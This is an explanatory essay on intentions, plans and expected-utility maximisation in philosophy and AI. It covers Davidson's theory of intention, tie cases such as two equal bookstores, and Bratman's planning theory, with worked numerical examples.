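# Intentions, plans and utility maximisation in rational agents and AI

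## Two models of a rational agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Its standard answer is that a rational agent compares its options and takes one with the highest expected utility, which combines how good each possible result would be with how likely it is. Philosophers of action start from the observation that people often decide well before they act, then carry out the decision without comparing the options again. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, has argued since the early 1980s that these advance decisions, or intentions, play a role in rational life that beliefs and desires alone cannot. The disagreement also matters in AI, because anyone who builds a program that acts over time must decide whether it should store plans and how firmly it should keep to them.

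A woman leaving for a long walk takes the umbrella by the door. She may have just weighed the chance of rain against the nuisance of carrying it. Or she may have decided last night, after hearing the forecast, and picked it up this morning without reconsidering. An onlooker would see the same movement either way. But if she decided last night, something carried the decision over to the morning, and the dispute is about what that is and whether a rational agent needs it.

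### Expected utility

The umbrella is a stock example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts numbers on it. The walker has two acts available, taking the umbrella and leaving it. The world may be in one of two states, rain or no rain, and she controls neither. Each act in each state has an outcome, and each outcome $o$ has a utility $U(o)$, a number for how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an act $A$ is then

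$$EU(A)=\sum_{o\in O}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of outcomes and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ on the supposition that she does $A$. (Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about how to read that supposition. They agree whenever the act has no bearing on the state, and umbrellas have no bearing on the weather.)

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry with something to carry is worth 5 to her, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with her hands free is worth 10.

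$$EU(\text{take})=0.6\times5+0.4\times5=5$$
$$EU(\text{leave})=0.6\times0+0.4\times10=4$$

So she should take it. The general rule behind this verdict is comparative utility maximisation, which says that an agent should, at each moment, choose an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of every alternative. If two options tie for highest, she may choose either.

The numbers need not stand for money or pleasure, and they need not be selfish. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, whatever the preference is for. The sizes do matter, though. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead. Her ranking of them has not changed, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 4.4 against 4 for taking it. A bare ranking of outcomes is therefore too little for the theory to work with; the agent also needs preferences between gambles, which fix how far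 apart the outcomes lie. (Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to any choice.)

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, which is rationality in pursuing whatever ends one has. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the theory's rivals, lists four major challenges to it. One is that some goods resist comparison, so requiring a single number for each outcome seems too strong.

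### Choices that follow one another

On a long walk, the walker can turn back at the first cloud, shelter under a tree, or press on, and what she does early affects what she can do later. AI researchers usually model such a series of choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. A state $s$ describes the present situation, including everything that affects what can happen next. An action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the chance of reaching each next state $s'$. A reward $R(s,a)$ is a number the agent receives for doing $a$ in $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

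A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent might reach. The value of a state is the best expected sum of rewards obtainable from there onwards:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

When the task has no end, modellers multiply the later terms by a discount factor a little below 1 to keep the sum finite. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action that attains the maximum.

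When a task does end, the agent can calculate backwards from the last choice. *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (Van Hees and Roy, 2007) gives a small example. At the start, the agent can take 40 and stop, or accept the toss of a fair coin. Heads pays 100, and tails leads to a choice between 0 and 100. The agent will take the 100 after tails, so the toss is worth $0.5\times100+0.5\times100=100$ and the agent should accept it. If the agent would for some reason take the 0 instead, the toss would be worth only 50. To choose well at the start, the agent therefore has to predict its own later choice, because the value of the toss depends on it.

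A policy resembles a plan but differs from it in two ways. It covers every state, including those the agent will never enter if it follows the policy, whereas people's plans leave many situations out. The agent also need not store its policy. A mathematician can write down the optimal policy of an agent that stores nothing and works out each step afresh. In an MDP whose rewards stay the same, that agent does exactly as well on average as one that computes the whole policy at the start and then follows it.

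The model therefore does not automatically include yesterday's decision. The walker at her door has the same forecast and the same utilities whether or not she made up her mind last night. A modeller can add "decided last night" to the description of the state, but whether that addition does what her decision did is a separate question.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions for later

Philosophers of action began by asking what makes a bodily movement something that a person did on purpose, a question that decision theorists mostly leave alone. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman uses the example of a man who raises his arm to signal for a cab. The man wants to signal for a cab and believes that raising his arm is a way to do it. On the belief-desire model, his action is intentional because it stands in the right relation, usually a causal one, to that desire and that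 belief, and no other mental state is required.

The classic statement is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons and Causes". Davidson held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, that an agent acts on a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions that have a certain feature and the belief that this action has it. On this account, when we mention the intention with which the man raised his arm, we redescribe his action in the light of that reason and do not name a further state of mind.

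The belief-desire model resembles expected utility theory, which uses probabilities for beliefs and utilities for desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the field as a theory of those attitudes as much as a theory of choice. Much of Davidson's early work was in decision theory, according to the encyclopedia's *Donald Davidson*. The two models still have different uses. A belief and a desire can explain why someone hailed a cab even if the bus would have been better, while the expected-utility formula ranks the cab against the bus. Neither model includes intention as a separate element.

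Anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense of being moved to bring it about, but people can want to do things they don't intend to do. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, imagines wanting both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that there is no time for both. It is rational to have both desires, but it would be irrational to intend both with the same knowledge. Even a very strong desire is not necessarily an intention, since someone can want more than anything to leave her job and not yet have decided to leave it.

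Intentions for the future are the hard case for the belief-desire model. When the man raises his arm, there is an action for his reason to cause and for others to redescribe. When someone intends to write a book review but has not even opened the book, there is no action yet to cause or redescribe. Davidson came to see this as a gap in his own theory. He called the phenomenon "pure intending" and in 1978 proposed that it consists in an all-out judgment, an unconditional verdict that the action is desirable. He also noticed that the problem extends to intentions during action. If such a state exists before the action, there is no good reason to deny that it is also present during the action, so the man hailing the cab has one too.

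Bratman reverses the order of explanation by starting with the future-directed intention, which is a present commitment to do something later. He treats this intention as part of a plan that guides further thinking.

### Ideal and bounded agents

The usefulness of such a commitment must depend partly on how much time and effort thinking takes. An ideal agent, in the sense common in decision theory, understands its whole decision problem, computes the solution without spending time or effort, and carries it out without error. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, acknowledged that this is a pretence. In the extreme case, he wrote in 1954, "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life", namely how to live. Van Hees and Roy conclude that an ideal agent has little use for a partial plan, which fixes an end and some steps and leaves the rest for later, because it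 can fill in every step now without effort.

A bounded agent takes time or resources to compute and deliberate. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) were designing an architecture for such artificial agents. They allowed that an agent without limits might maximise expected utility afresh at every instant. Real agents need time to calculate, and the longer they take, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind the calculation. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* makes a stronger claim in its abstract, that a realistic agent cannot even aim to find optimal plans.

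One way to repair the maximising model is to include the time and effort of thinking in the calculation, so that further deliberation becomes one more act with an expected utility. Savage considered this and suspected that it leads to an endless regress, because deciding whether to keep thinking is itself thinking, which also takes time and effort.

Bratman gives two main reasons why people form intentions for the future. The first is that their capacity to deliberate is limited; as he puts it, "we are not frictionless deliberators". The second is that they need to coordinate with other people and with themselves at later times. If intentions are only a remedy for slow thinking, a fast enough machine could do without them, but it is less clear that speed alone would remove the need to coordinate.

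### Three questions

Arguments about intention and utility conflate three questions that can be answered separately: whether an intention is a distinct state of mind, whether rationality requires intentions to be stable, and whether a decision-theoretic model can represent them. For example, a philosopher can accept that intentions are distinct states and still see nothing irrational in dropping one on a whim. Writing a program that keeps to its plans also doesn't require an engineer to hold any view about human minds.

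Bratman's view that intention is a distinct mental state has two kinds of opponent. Sinhababu (2013) argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. Michael Thompson, following Elizabeth Anscombe, denies that intending is a mental state at all. He holds that to intend an action is to be already under way with it, however barely. Ordinary speech gives this view some support, since we can say today that "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficult case of intending to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which involves no preparatory step to be under way with.

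Stability is an intention's resistance to being reconsidered or dropped when nothing relevant has changed. Whether rationality requires it is a real question only when the options tie, when a fresh comparison would now go the other way, or when making the comparison takes more effort than it is worth. If the umbrella still comes out ahead on the walker's numbers this morning, she should take it regardless of last night's decision. Bratman holds that it is often reasonable to act on a prior intention even if the agent would, just as reasonably, have abandoned it on reconsidering. Davidson had likened an intention to "an interim report", which has no general claim on the agent once her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny are even more sceptical about two related demands, that intentions be consistent and that an agent who intends an end also intend the necessary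 means. They regard these demands as a myth and hold that there are only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another.

Van Hees and Roy ask whether a decision-theoretic framework can account for agents that commit themselves by forming intentions. The answer depends on what the model has to represent. If it only has to produce the right behaviour, this is easy, since with enough freedom in assigning rewards almost any course of action can come out best. Or the modeller might want part of the model to function as an intention, which forms at one time, persists, and affects which options the agent considers later. Suppose someone models the walker by subtracting a little utility whenever she goes back on last night's decision. The model then predicts that she will take the umbrella even when the forecast has improved slightly, but it also attributes to her a dislike of changing her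 mind, which she may not have.

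## Davidson's account of intention and the choice between two equal bookstores

Davidson tried for fifteen years to explain intention with little more than belief and desire. Looking back on those papers in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) admitted that he had expected intending to do something later to be the easy part. It was the hardest, and he came to think that the other uses of "intention" depend on it. An agent whose intentions are all-out judgments looks a lot like the agent of decision theory, and we can ask of both what happens when two options tie.

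### Reasons that cause actions

In 1963, Davidson gave the example of James, who goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother. Davidson denied that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" names anything, although it looks like a name (quoted in Butterfill, *Mindreading & Joint Action*). James wanted to please his mother, believed that going to church would please her, and went because of that desire and belief.

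A later example of Davidson's shows that "because" can't mean just any kind of causation. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip slackens. His want and his belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson therefore required the want and the belief to cause the action "in the right way". He had hoped to define the right way without circularity, but Luca Ferrero reports in *A Companion to Davidson* that Davidson later despaired of doing so.

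### Desirable in one respect, and desirable

Davidson next changed his account in a 1970 paper on weakness of will, which is acting intentionally against one's own better judgment. On his 1963 account, one could reconstruct the reasoning behind an action as a short deduction: eating something sweet is desirable, this is sweet, so eating this is desirable. But eating something poisonous is undesirable, so if the sweet is poisonous, two plausible principles imply that eating it is both desirable and undesirable. Davidson avoided this contradiction by weakening the principles. On the new account, a desire for something sweet corresponds to a prima facie judgment that an action is desirable *in so far as* it is the eating of something sweet. It doesn't follow that the action is desirable without qualification.

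Bayne (2002), in *Pure Intentions*, traces the worry to Elizabeth Anscombe, who called a premise such as "do everything conducive to not having a car crash" insane because a driver can usually avoid a crash in a hundred different ways, many of them incompatible. Davidson's weaker principles deal with sweets that have something else wrong with them, but Anscombe's driver has a further problem, which is too many good options that exclude one another. The same problem arises in the choice between the two bookstores.

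If desires supply only prima facie judgments, something else must lead to action, and Ferrero separates the steps involved. For example, a man who has to be up at six is still reading at midnight. He judges that reading on is desirable in so far as the book is exciting, and that sleeping is desirable in so far as he will be rested. Weighing everything he can think of, he judges that sleeping is better. Davidson called this an all-things-considered judgment, and it is still conditional on the things considered. To act, the man needs an all-out judgment, which is unconditional. If he is rational, he drops the condition and goes to sleep. But he may pass straight from "reading is exciting" to the all-out judgment that reading on is desirable, and then he reads on, intentionally but irrationally.

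A rational agent, then, makes an all-out judgment in favour of whichever option comes out best in the weighing. So it is fair to test the theory with utilities, as long as the agent is not weak-willed.

### Pure intending

The paper "Intending" (1978) opens with someone who intends to build a squirrel house. He may never have deliberated about it, and he may never take any step towards building it. Davidson used this example to illustrate pure intending, which his 1963 account could not cover.

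Davidson thought such cases were everywhere, and he argued for this with the example of writing the word "action". While he is writing the "a", he already intends to write the "c". His attitude to writing the whole word is hard to distinguish from the one he had just before he started writing. So anyone doing something that takes time also intends to do the rest of it. Davidson acknowledged that this partly undermined his claim about James.

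Davidson then asked what sort of state an intention could be, and considered several candidates. He did not object to counting forming an intention as an action, but he thought this explained very little, because the resulting state would still need describing.

Forming an intention is different from making oneself a promise. Promises depend on specific conventions and create obligations that stay in force even after the person who made them has lost interest. Someone who breaks a promise owes the other person an explanation or an apology. A man who gives up on the squirrel house because he has changed his mind no longer has the intention, and he normally owes nobody anything, himself included.

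Davidson took longer to reject the proposal that an intention is a belief that one will do the thing intended. He imagined pressing hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, without being confident that the pressure would reach the tenth sheet. If it does, he has made ten copies intentionally, though he didn't believe he was doing so. Paul Grice, who held that strictly speaking one intends only what one is sure of doing, had described a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said "if I am not in prison". Davidson replied that there is no end to such conditions, since the man also won't go if he changes his mind or something else gets in the way, and that a statement including them all would tell his listener almost nothing.

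Davidson's strongest argument against the prediction view is that a person's reasons for intending to do something need not be evidence that she will do it. A sailor sees a squall coming and intends to reef the mainsail. Her reasons are that the squall is coming, that it would be a shame to capsize, and that reefing will prevent it. None of these is, by itself, evidence that she will reef. To predict what she will do, an observer would need further facts about her, such as whether she has noticed the squall and cares about the boat.

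Davidson also distinguished intention from desire, the last remaining candidate for what an intention is. He wants to go to London next week and believes that he could, but he does not intend to go because the trip would interfere with things he wants more. Wanting corresponds to a prima facie judgment. He concluded that an intention is an all-out judgment about one's own future action, made in light of one's beliefs.

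### How beliefs limit the judgment

Someone eating a sweet can make an all-out judgment that *this* act of eating is desirable. Before she eats, her judgment can only be about a kind of action, and it would be mad to judge every act of eating something sweet desirable, since some sweets are poisonous. Davidson's solution was to let the agent's beliefs limit which acts the judgment covers. She does not believe that she will come across a poisonous sweet, so she can judge that any act of eating something sweet that she is going to perform would be desirable, given the rest of what she believes.

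More formally, let $F$ be the set of futures consistent with the agent's beliefs. She intends to do $A$ when she judges, without qualification, that doing $A$ is desirable in every future in $F in which she does it. If she thinks $A$ is impossible, $F$ contains no such future, so she has nothing to judge and cannot intend to do $A$.

The beliefs are not part of the intention. A man who intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow expects to be hungry, and he would not eat if he weren't. But saying that he intends to eat *if* he is hungry would be less accurate, because it leaves out that he expects to be. Davidson did recognise conditional intentions, such as a guest's intention to leave a party early if the music is too loud, where her dislike of loud music is already a reason for her. But adding "if I can" never makes the statement of an intention more accurate, because being unable to leave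 is no reason for or against leaving.

In 1985 Davidson withdrew one part of this account, in remarks quoted in Hossein Khani's *Davidson on Pure Intending*. He said he had been wrong to suggest that a person can pick out a past or present action but not a future one, since "the breakfast I shall eat tomorrow" does so. He still identified intention with an all-out judgment.

### Two equal bookstores

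Bratman (1999) argues in *Davidson's Theory of Intention*, first published in 1985, that Davidson's theory faces "a pair of serious difficulties". Ulatowski (2021) sets out the bookstore case step by step in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*. A shopper can stop at one of two bookstores on her way home but not at both, and she finds them equally attractive. The question is what she intends.

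The answer depends on what "desirable" means in the all-out judgment. The judgment has to be comparative, since the shopper is choosing, but the comparison could be weak (at least as desirable as every alternative) or strong (more desirable than every alternative). Suppose a visit to either shop is worth 10 to her and going straight home is worth 0.

| Option | Utility | At least as good as every alternative? | Better than every alternative? |
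|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at bookstore A | 10 | Yes | No |
| Stop at bookstore B | 10 | Yes | No |
| Go straight home | 0 | No | No |

If intentions are weak judgments, she intends to stop at A and also intends to stop at B, though she knows she cannot do both. This breaks agglomeration, a rule that Bratman takes to govern rational intentions. Under this rule, if it is rational for her to intend to stop at A and rational for her to intend to stop at B, it should be rational for her to intend to stop at both.

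If intentions are strong judgments, she doesn't intend to stop at either store. But people in her position make up their minds all the time. She can decide at lunch to go to A and still think B would have been just as good. She then has an intention without a matching strong judgment.

Stopping at one shop or the other is worth 10 and going home is worth 0. So even on the strong reading, she can judge "one or the other" better than its only alternative and intend that. But she still has to turn left or right at the junction, and she doesn't judge either direction better.

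This is the problem of Buridan's ass, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, in which a donkey stands midway between two equally appetising bales of hay and starves. Ulatowski defines the problem by three conditions: the agent can have only one of two options, prefers neither to the other, and prefers having one of them to having none. Comparative utility maximisation rules out starving, which has the lowest utility, but permits either bale. Davidson's weak judgment amounts to the claim that this rule permits an option. An intention to go to A is a choice of one permitted option over another. Further judgments about desirability will not produce that intention, because the agent's judgments are already complete and correct.

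A defender might answer that exact ties are rare. If A were worth 10.01, the shopper would intend A and not B on either reading. But ties are common enough in shops. In Ulatowski's example, Colleen wants a bottle of cola from a fridge that holds two identical rows of it. Ferrero adds that people seem to form some intentions on the spur of the moment for no reason, and those fit the judgment account no better.

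Ulatowski doubts that Bratman's appeal to plans does any better than Davidson's judgments. He objects that settling on A in advance does not show that A was the correct option. This seems to ask for too much, because in a tie there is no fact about which option is more desirable, and so an account of intention need not identify one. It only has to allow the shopper to settle on A without making a mistake. Ulatowski also imagines that Colleen plans to take a bottle from the left row in the fridge and then finds three rows. He argues that if she can drop the plan when she sees them, making it was useless. But a plan that fails when the fridge is arranged differently may still have been useful on all the days when the fridge was as she expected.

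### Two novels, one in stock

Bratman's other difficulty can arise without a tie. A shopper wants two novels and knows that the shop has exactly one of them in stock, but doesn't know which. The longer novel is worth 10 to her, the shorter one 8, and leaving with nothing 0. Each novel is equally likely to be in stock.

Both purchases pass Davidson's test, even on the strong reading. In every future she thinks possible where she buys the longer novel, the shorter one is not on the shelf, so her only alternative is to leave with nothing, and buying beats leaving by 10 to 0. In every future she thinks possible where she buys the shorter novel, the longer one is missing, and buying beats leaving by 8 to 0. So she intends to buy the longer novel and she also intends to buy the shorter one. But she thinks it impossible to buy both, and Davidson holds that nobody can intend what she believes impossible.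 Agglomeration fails again because she cannot combine her two intentions into an intention to buy both novels.

Davidson might deny that she intends either purchase, since she has only an even chance of making it, and some of what he wrote supports this. He described the eater of sweets as assuming that nothing will come up to make the eating impossible, and the shopper can't assume that about either book. But he also held that mere uncertainty need not weaken an intention, and the man with the carbon paper is just as uncertain as she is. If intending something required believing that one will succeed, as Grice thought, the shopper would intend neither purchase and the case would fail, but Davidson had argued against that requirement.

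For a decision theorist the case is easy. The best policy is to buy whichever novel is there, which is worth

$$0.5\times10+0.5\times8=9$$

against 5 for a policy of buying only the longer novel and 4 for buying only the shorter. In terms of intentions, the shopper has two conditional ones: to buy the longer novel if it is in stock, and to buy the shorter novel if that is in stock. She can hold both without any conflict, because at most one condition will come true.

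It is less clear that Davidson can use this repair. "If it is in stock" looks like a specific version of "if I can". An empty shelf prevents her from buying the novel but gives her no reason not to want it, and by his test such a condition adds nothing to the statement of an intention. He might reply that she is explicitly considering what to do in different contingencies, which is where he thought genuine conditional intentions belong. But he would then need a different test to tell genuine conditions from bogus ones.

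Butterfill gives a related argument, adapted from a later paper of Bratman's. Someone wants to earn more and judges that getting a new job would be desirable. For each day of her life, she also wants to take it easy that day, and judges that not getting a new job *that day* would be desirable. She can rationally make all these judgments, and they may all be true. But it would be irrational to have all the corresponding intentions, because together they rule out ever getting the job. As it stands, this argument is weaker than the one about the novels. Each judgment rests on a single desire, so Davidson could classify them all as prima facie and deny that any of them is an intention. He can't do the same in the novels case, because the shopper has already taken everything she believes and wants into account.

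### What Davidson replied

Davidson replied to each contributor at the end of the 1985 volume, as McGinn mentions in his review, *Weak Wills*. Hossein Khani quotes several passages from these replies. Davidson still held that the all-out judgment "is not distinct from the intention: it is identical with it". He added that a rational judgment takes account of all the agent's relevant beliefs, including her beliefs about what else she intends.

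With this addition, the theory can explain how an intention the shopper already has keeps out a rival. If she already intends to stop at A, she will normally believe that she is going there, so she no longer regards a visit to B as open and no longer judges in favour of it. The theory cannot explain how she came to have that intention, because until she settled on A her beliefs left both visits open and her judgments favoured them equally. She still had to select one, and Davidson himself wrote in the reply that the requirement of consistency with one's beliefs reduces the number of alternatives but "does not help select one".

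The novels are an even harder case for Davidson. The shopper may know that she intends to buy the longer one, but she does not know that she will succeed, so buying the shorter one remains possible and desirable. Davidson could say that a rational agent does not have intentions that she cannot carry out together, but that requirement applies to intentions, not to judgments of desirability. The shopper can reasonably think that buying each novel would be good while knowing that only one is for sale.

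Ulatowski defends Davidson along similar lines. In his view, Bratman was wrong to assume that only ordinary desires and beliefs can contribute to an all-out judgment. Davidson likened an intention to an interim report based on everything the agent now knows and believes, and nothing in that description excludes the plans she has already made. This reading of Davidson seems right, but it lets plans into the theory without explaining what a plan is. If a plan is just another all-out judgment, the same problem with ties arises one step earlier, when the agent forms the plan. Ulatowski also treats Davidson's all-out judgments as if they were all-things-considered judgments, but this mistake doesn't affect the bookstore argument because the two shops tie under both.

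Hossein Khani (2021) proposes a more radical defence, though his main concerns are self-knowledge and meaning. He reads Davidson through Crispin Wright, a philosopher who holds that a person's own best judgments about her intentions settle what they are. On this reading, provided certain conditions hold,

$$S \text{ intends to do } A \iff S \text{ judges that } S \text{ intends to do } A$$

The conditions are roughly that $S$ has the concepts she needs, is paying attention and is not deceiving herself. Wright also claims that her judgment makes it true that she has the intention, rather than detecting a fact that was already there. Hossein Khani thinks Davidson needs a formula like this because Davidson denied that intention reduces to anything more familiar, yet "judges that doing $A$ is desirable" looks like such a reduction.

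Under this formula, the shopper can judge that she intends to stop at A without judging that she intends to stop at B, even if the shops are equally good, because her judgment is no longer about how good they are. But this defence gives up the part of the theory that Bratman attacked. Davidson wrote that to intend an action is to hold that an action of that sort is desirable in the light of one's beliefs, and the formula leaves out desirability.

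The bookstore case is also a problem for one of Hossein Khani's arguments for the change. He claims that "intending to do $A$" and "judging $A$ all-out desirable" are interchangeable for Davidson, as "water" and "H₂O" are, so one may replace the other in the formula. But a shopper who has decided on A while judging B equally desirable has one intention and either two such judgments or none, so anyone who accepts that description of her cannot swap the phrases. The case also raises the question of what leads her to judge that she intends A and not B. The natural answer is that she has decided on A, but then the decision came before the judgment that was supposed to constitute it.

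### Tie-breaking rules and coins

A simpler solution is to give the shopper a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. She will then choose A. If her utilities stay the same, she will choose A each time she repeats the comparison during the week, without having to remember her earlier decision. If she knows that she follows the rule, she can also predict on Monday that she will be at A on Saturday and arrange to meet a friend nearby. An agent can therefore behave as if it had an intention while storing only a rule and its preferences.

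This supports the maximising model, but it does not save Davidson's identification. The shopper doesn't care even a little about alphabetical order, so the rule can't work by making A more desirable to her. She must therefore choose A because of the rule, while still judging the two shops equally desirable.

The same point is clearer if she tosses a coin on Monday, heads for A and tails for B, and it lands heads. Each visit is still worth 10, so she still intends both on the weak reading and neither on the strong reading. The toss can make a difference in only two ways. She might have a separate wish to follow the result of the toss, which would make A worth slightly more, but many people who toss a coin have no such wish and only want to get the matter over with. Otherwise, she lets the result stand until Saturday, which is a commitment to A.

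The coin may not help her if she does not stick to the result. If she ignores each result as soon as she has it and tosses again at each of five junctions on the way, the chance that all five tosses agree is $2\times(1/2)^5$, or one in sixteen.

Someone who wants to do without commitments can also reply that, in practice, the tie seldom lasts. After a few steps towards A, the shopper is nearer to A than to B, so a fresh comparison gives her a reason to carry on. Preparations made days ahead can break the tie too. Suppose that on Monday she can reserve a parking space beside either shop, and that having one makes Saturday's visit to that shop worth 11 instead of 10. The two reservations are equally good, so she picks one. If she reserves the space at A, then on Saturday A is worth 11 and B only 10, and she can choose A without relying on Monday's decision. If there is nothing to prepare, she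 can leave the choice until Saturday. So an agent that can pick between equally good actions in the present will often need no stored commitment.

The reply works for behaviour, but it relies on picking, and picking an option is not the same as judging it desirable. When the shopper clicks on the space at A, she judges both clicks equally good but makes only one. Davidson had suggested that a brief intentional action might be identical with the all-out judgment in its favour. Here the shopper has a judgment in favour of each click on the weak reading and none on the strong reading, so neither reading matches the single click she makes.

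Bratman traces both difficulties to a limited view of what intentions do in practical reasoning. In a passage that Butterfill quotes, he complains that on Davidson's account future intentions are "mere spin-offs of practical reasoning". The shopper reasons from her beliefs and desires to an intention, then has no significant use for it in further reasoning. Bratman wants her to be able to reason from her decision to stop at A when she works out which bus to take and what else to fit into the afternoon.

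## Bratman's planning theory and a flight home on Sunday

Bratman set out his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which is mostly about the time between forming an intention and acting on it. When he summarised the book five years later, he used a trip of his own as the example. He is staying in a hotel and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

### From the hotel to the airport

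Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to reach the airport, which he would not otherwise have had to think about. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can rule the limousine out without working out how good it would be. In Bratman's terms, the intentions he already has provide a "filter of admissibility" on his options. A Sunday lunch three hours out of town would fail the same filter, because he couldn't get back in time for his flight.

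A cab and a bus both fit his plan, provided he leaves after seeing his friend. He compares them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Expected utility theory fits this last step well, and his plan has only shortened the list of options he compares.

A decision theorist could do without the filter by counting the lost afternoon against the limousine. Suppose the limousine ride is worth 9 to him, the cab 7 and the bus 6, and seeing his friend is worth 5. The totals are then 9, 12 and 11, so he takes the cab, just as he would have done with the filter. But suppose the limousine ride were worth 13, perhaps because a possible employer will be on it. The full comparison would now favour the limousine by 13 to 12, and with the filter he would never make that comparison. So the filter saves him work and occasionally costs him the best option. (Programmers who built agents on Bratman's theory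 had to decide when such an option should get through anyway.)

When the time comes, the intention normally controls what he does. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will at least try to take one.

Other people can also rely on the intention. His spouse plans to meet him when he arrives, and only needs to know which flight he intends to take. To predict the flight from his preferences, his spouse would have to know the fares and how much he dislikes arriving late. If two flights suited him equally well, even this information would not be enough.

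The prediction is only as reliable as his habit of sticking to plans. Bratman gives the example of a lunch appointment. He will be more willing to arrange lunch with someone, and to go out of his way to turn up, if he knows that the other person doesn't readily reconsider such plans. People also rely on their own tendency to stick to plans. Someone starting work on a book can more easily justify early sacrifices if she expects to keep working on it.

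### Consistency, means and stability

Plans that clash are poor tools for coordination, and this is Bratman's argument for a norm of consistency. He distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Let $R_i$ be the set of futures in which the agent realises her $i$-th intention, and let $F$ again be the set of futures consistent with her beliefs. Her intentions are weakly consistent if she could realise them all together in some possible future:

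$$R_1\cap R_2\cap\dots\cap R_n\neq\varnothing$$

They are strongly consistent if she could do so while her beliefs are true:

$$F\cap R_1\cap R_2\cap\dots\cap R_n\neq\varnothing$$

Other things equal, a rational agent's intentions should be strongly consistent, meaning that the agent could carry them all out if the agent's beliefs were true. The traveller's intentions to take the limousine and to meet the friend don't meet this standard, because the traveller's beliefs about the timetable rule out doing both.

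The norm does not require an agent to believe that she will succeed. Bratman imagines cycling home intending to stop at a bookstore, knowing that he often goes into "automatic pilot" on his bike and may forget. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, so his intention and beliefs are consistent. He also rejects the compromise that intending to do something requires believing that success is more likely than not, because that would violate agglomeration. If someone has a 0.7 chance of doing A and an independent 0.7 chance of doing B, her chance of doing both is only 0.49, so under that requirement she could rationally intend each but not both.

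Someone with a full diary can reasonably violate the norm. Suppose a woman has a hundred appointments this year and an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping each one. Her chance of keeping them all is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent, so she reasonably believes that she will miss at least one. Her intentions are then inconsistent with her beliefs, but it would be silly to cancel an appointment to fix that. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) acknowledges that the norm needs exceptions, which his original "other things equal" allows, and refers to Sam Shpall's paper "The Calendar Paradox" for an extended discussion.

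Bratman's norm of means-end coherence requires an agent to fill in her plan with sub-plans at least as extensive as she believes it now requires. The traveller needn't have chosen between the cab and the bus on Friday, but he must have chosen by Sunday evening. The norm doesn't require an agent to intend every known part of an action. A skilled basketball player knows that her jump shot includes stopping on her left foot, but Bratman thinks she can rationally intend the shot without also intending that step. The norm also doesn't apply to foreseen side effects. A marathon runner may expect to wear down her shoes, but she doesn't look for ways to do it, and Bratman takes this as a sign that she doesn't intend to wear them down.

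Stability is the norm against reconsidering a settled intention when nothing relevant has changed. Bratman extends it to some cases in which the agent learns something new. But if the traveller learns that the airport will be closed all day, he has to reconsider, because he can't rationally intend to do what he believes he can't. Bratman defends these norms on the grounds that planning is useful, but philosophers dispute whether its usefulness gives an agent a reason to follow them in a particular case.

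### Why he leaves the plan unfinished

On Friday, Bratman's plan does not yet include when he will leave the hotel or how he will get to the airport. People's plans are normally partial in this way, partly because their deliberation is limited. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman adds that people often do better to wait until they know more. For example, if he plans to visit his sister in Boston next month, he should get an airline ticket soon, but he can leave open how he will travel from the airport to her house.

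Suppose a trip involves five details with four options each. There are $4^5=1024$ complete plans to compare, but if he settles one detail at a time, he looks at only $5\times4=20$ options. However, he may miss a good combination whose parts look unattractive individually.

In a footnote, Bratman suggests that the content of a plan might be a partial function from circumstances to actions, meaning a rule that specifies an action for only some circumstances.

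Plans are also hierarchical. The traveller wants to get home, so he intends to fly on Sunday, so he intends to get to the airport, so he intends to take the bus. If the bus drivers go on strike, he can switch to a cab without changing any of the higher steps. His spouse's arrangements depend on the flight, not the bus, so they don't have to change either. Changing the lower steps can even be a sign of commitment to the higher ones. Bratman notes that someone who intends to hit a target will normally change her aim when she learns more about where the target is.

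### Two targets, only one of which can be hit

In "Two Faces of Intention", Bratman argues that the consistency norm conflicts with the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. His example begins with a video game in which the player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and she doubts that she will succeed, but she is skilled, and if she hits the target in the way she was trying to, she hits it intentionally. She is also ambidextrous, so she starts playing a second game with her other hand. Bratman then links the machines so that they shut down if both missiles are about to hit. The player knows that she can hit either target but not both, and there is a reward for hitting either one.

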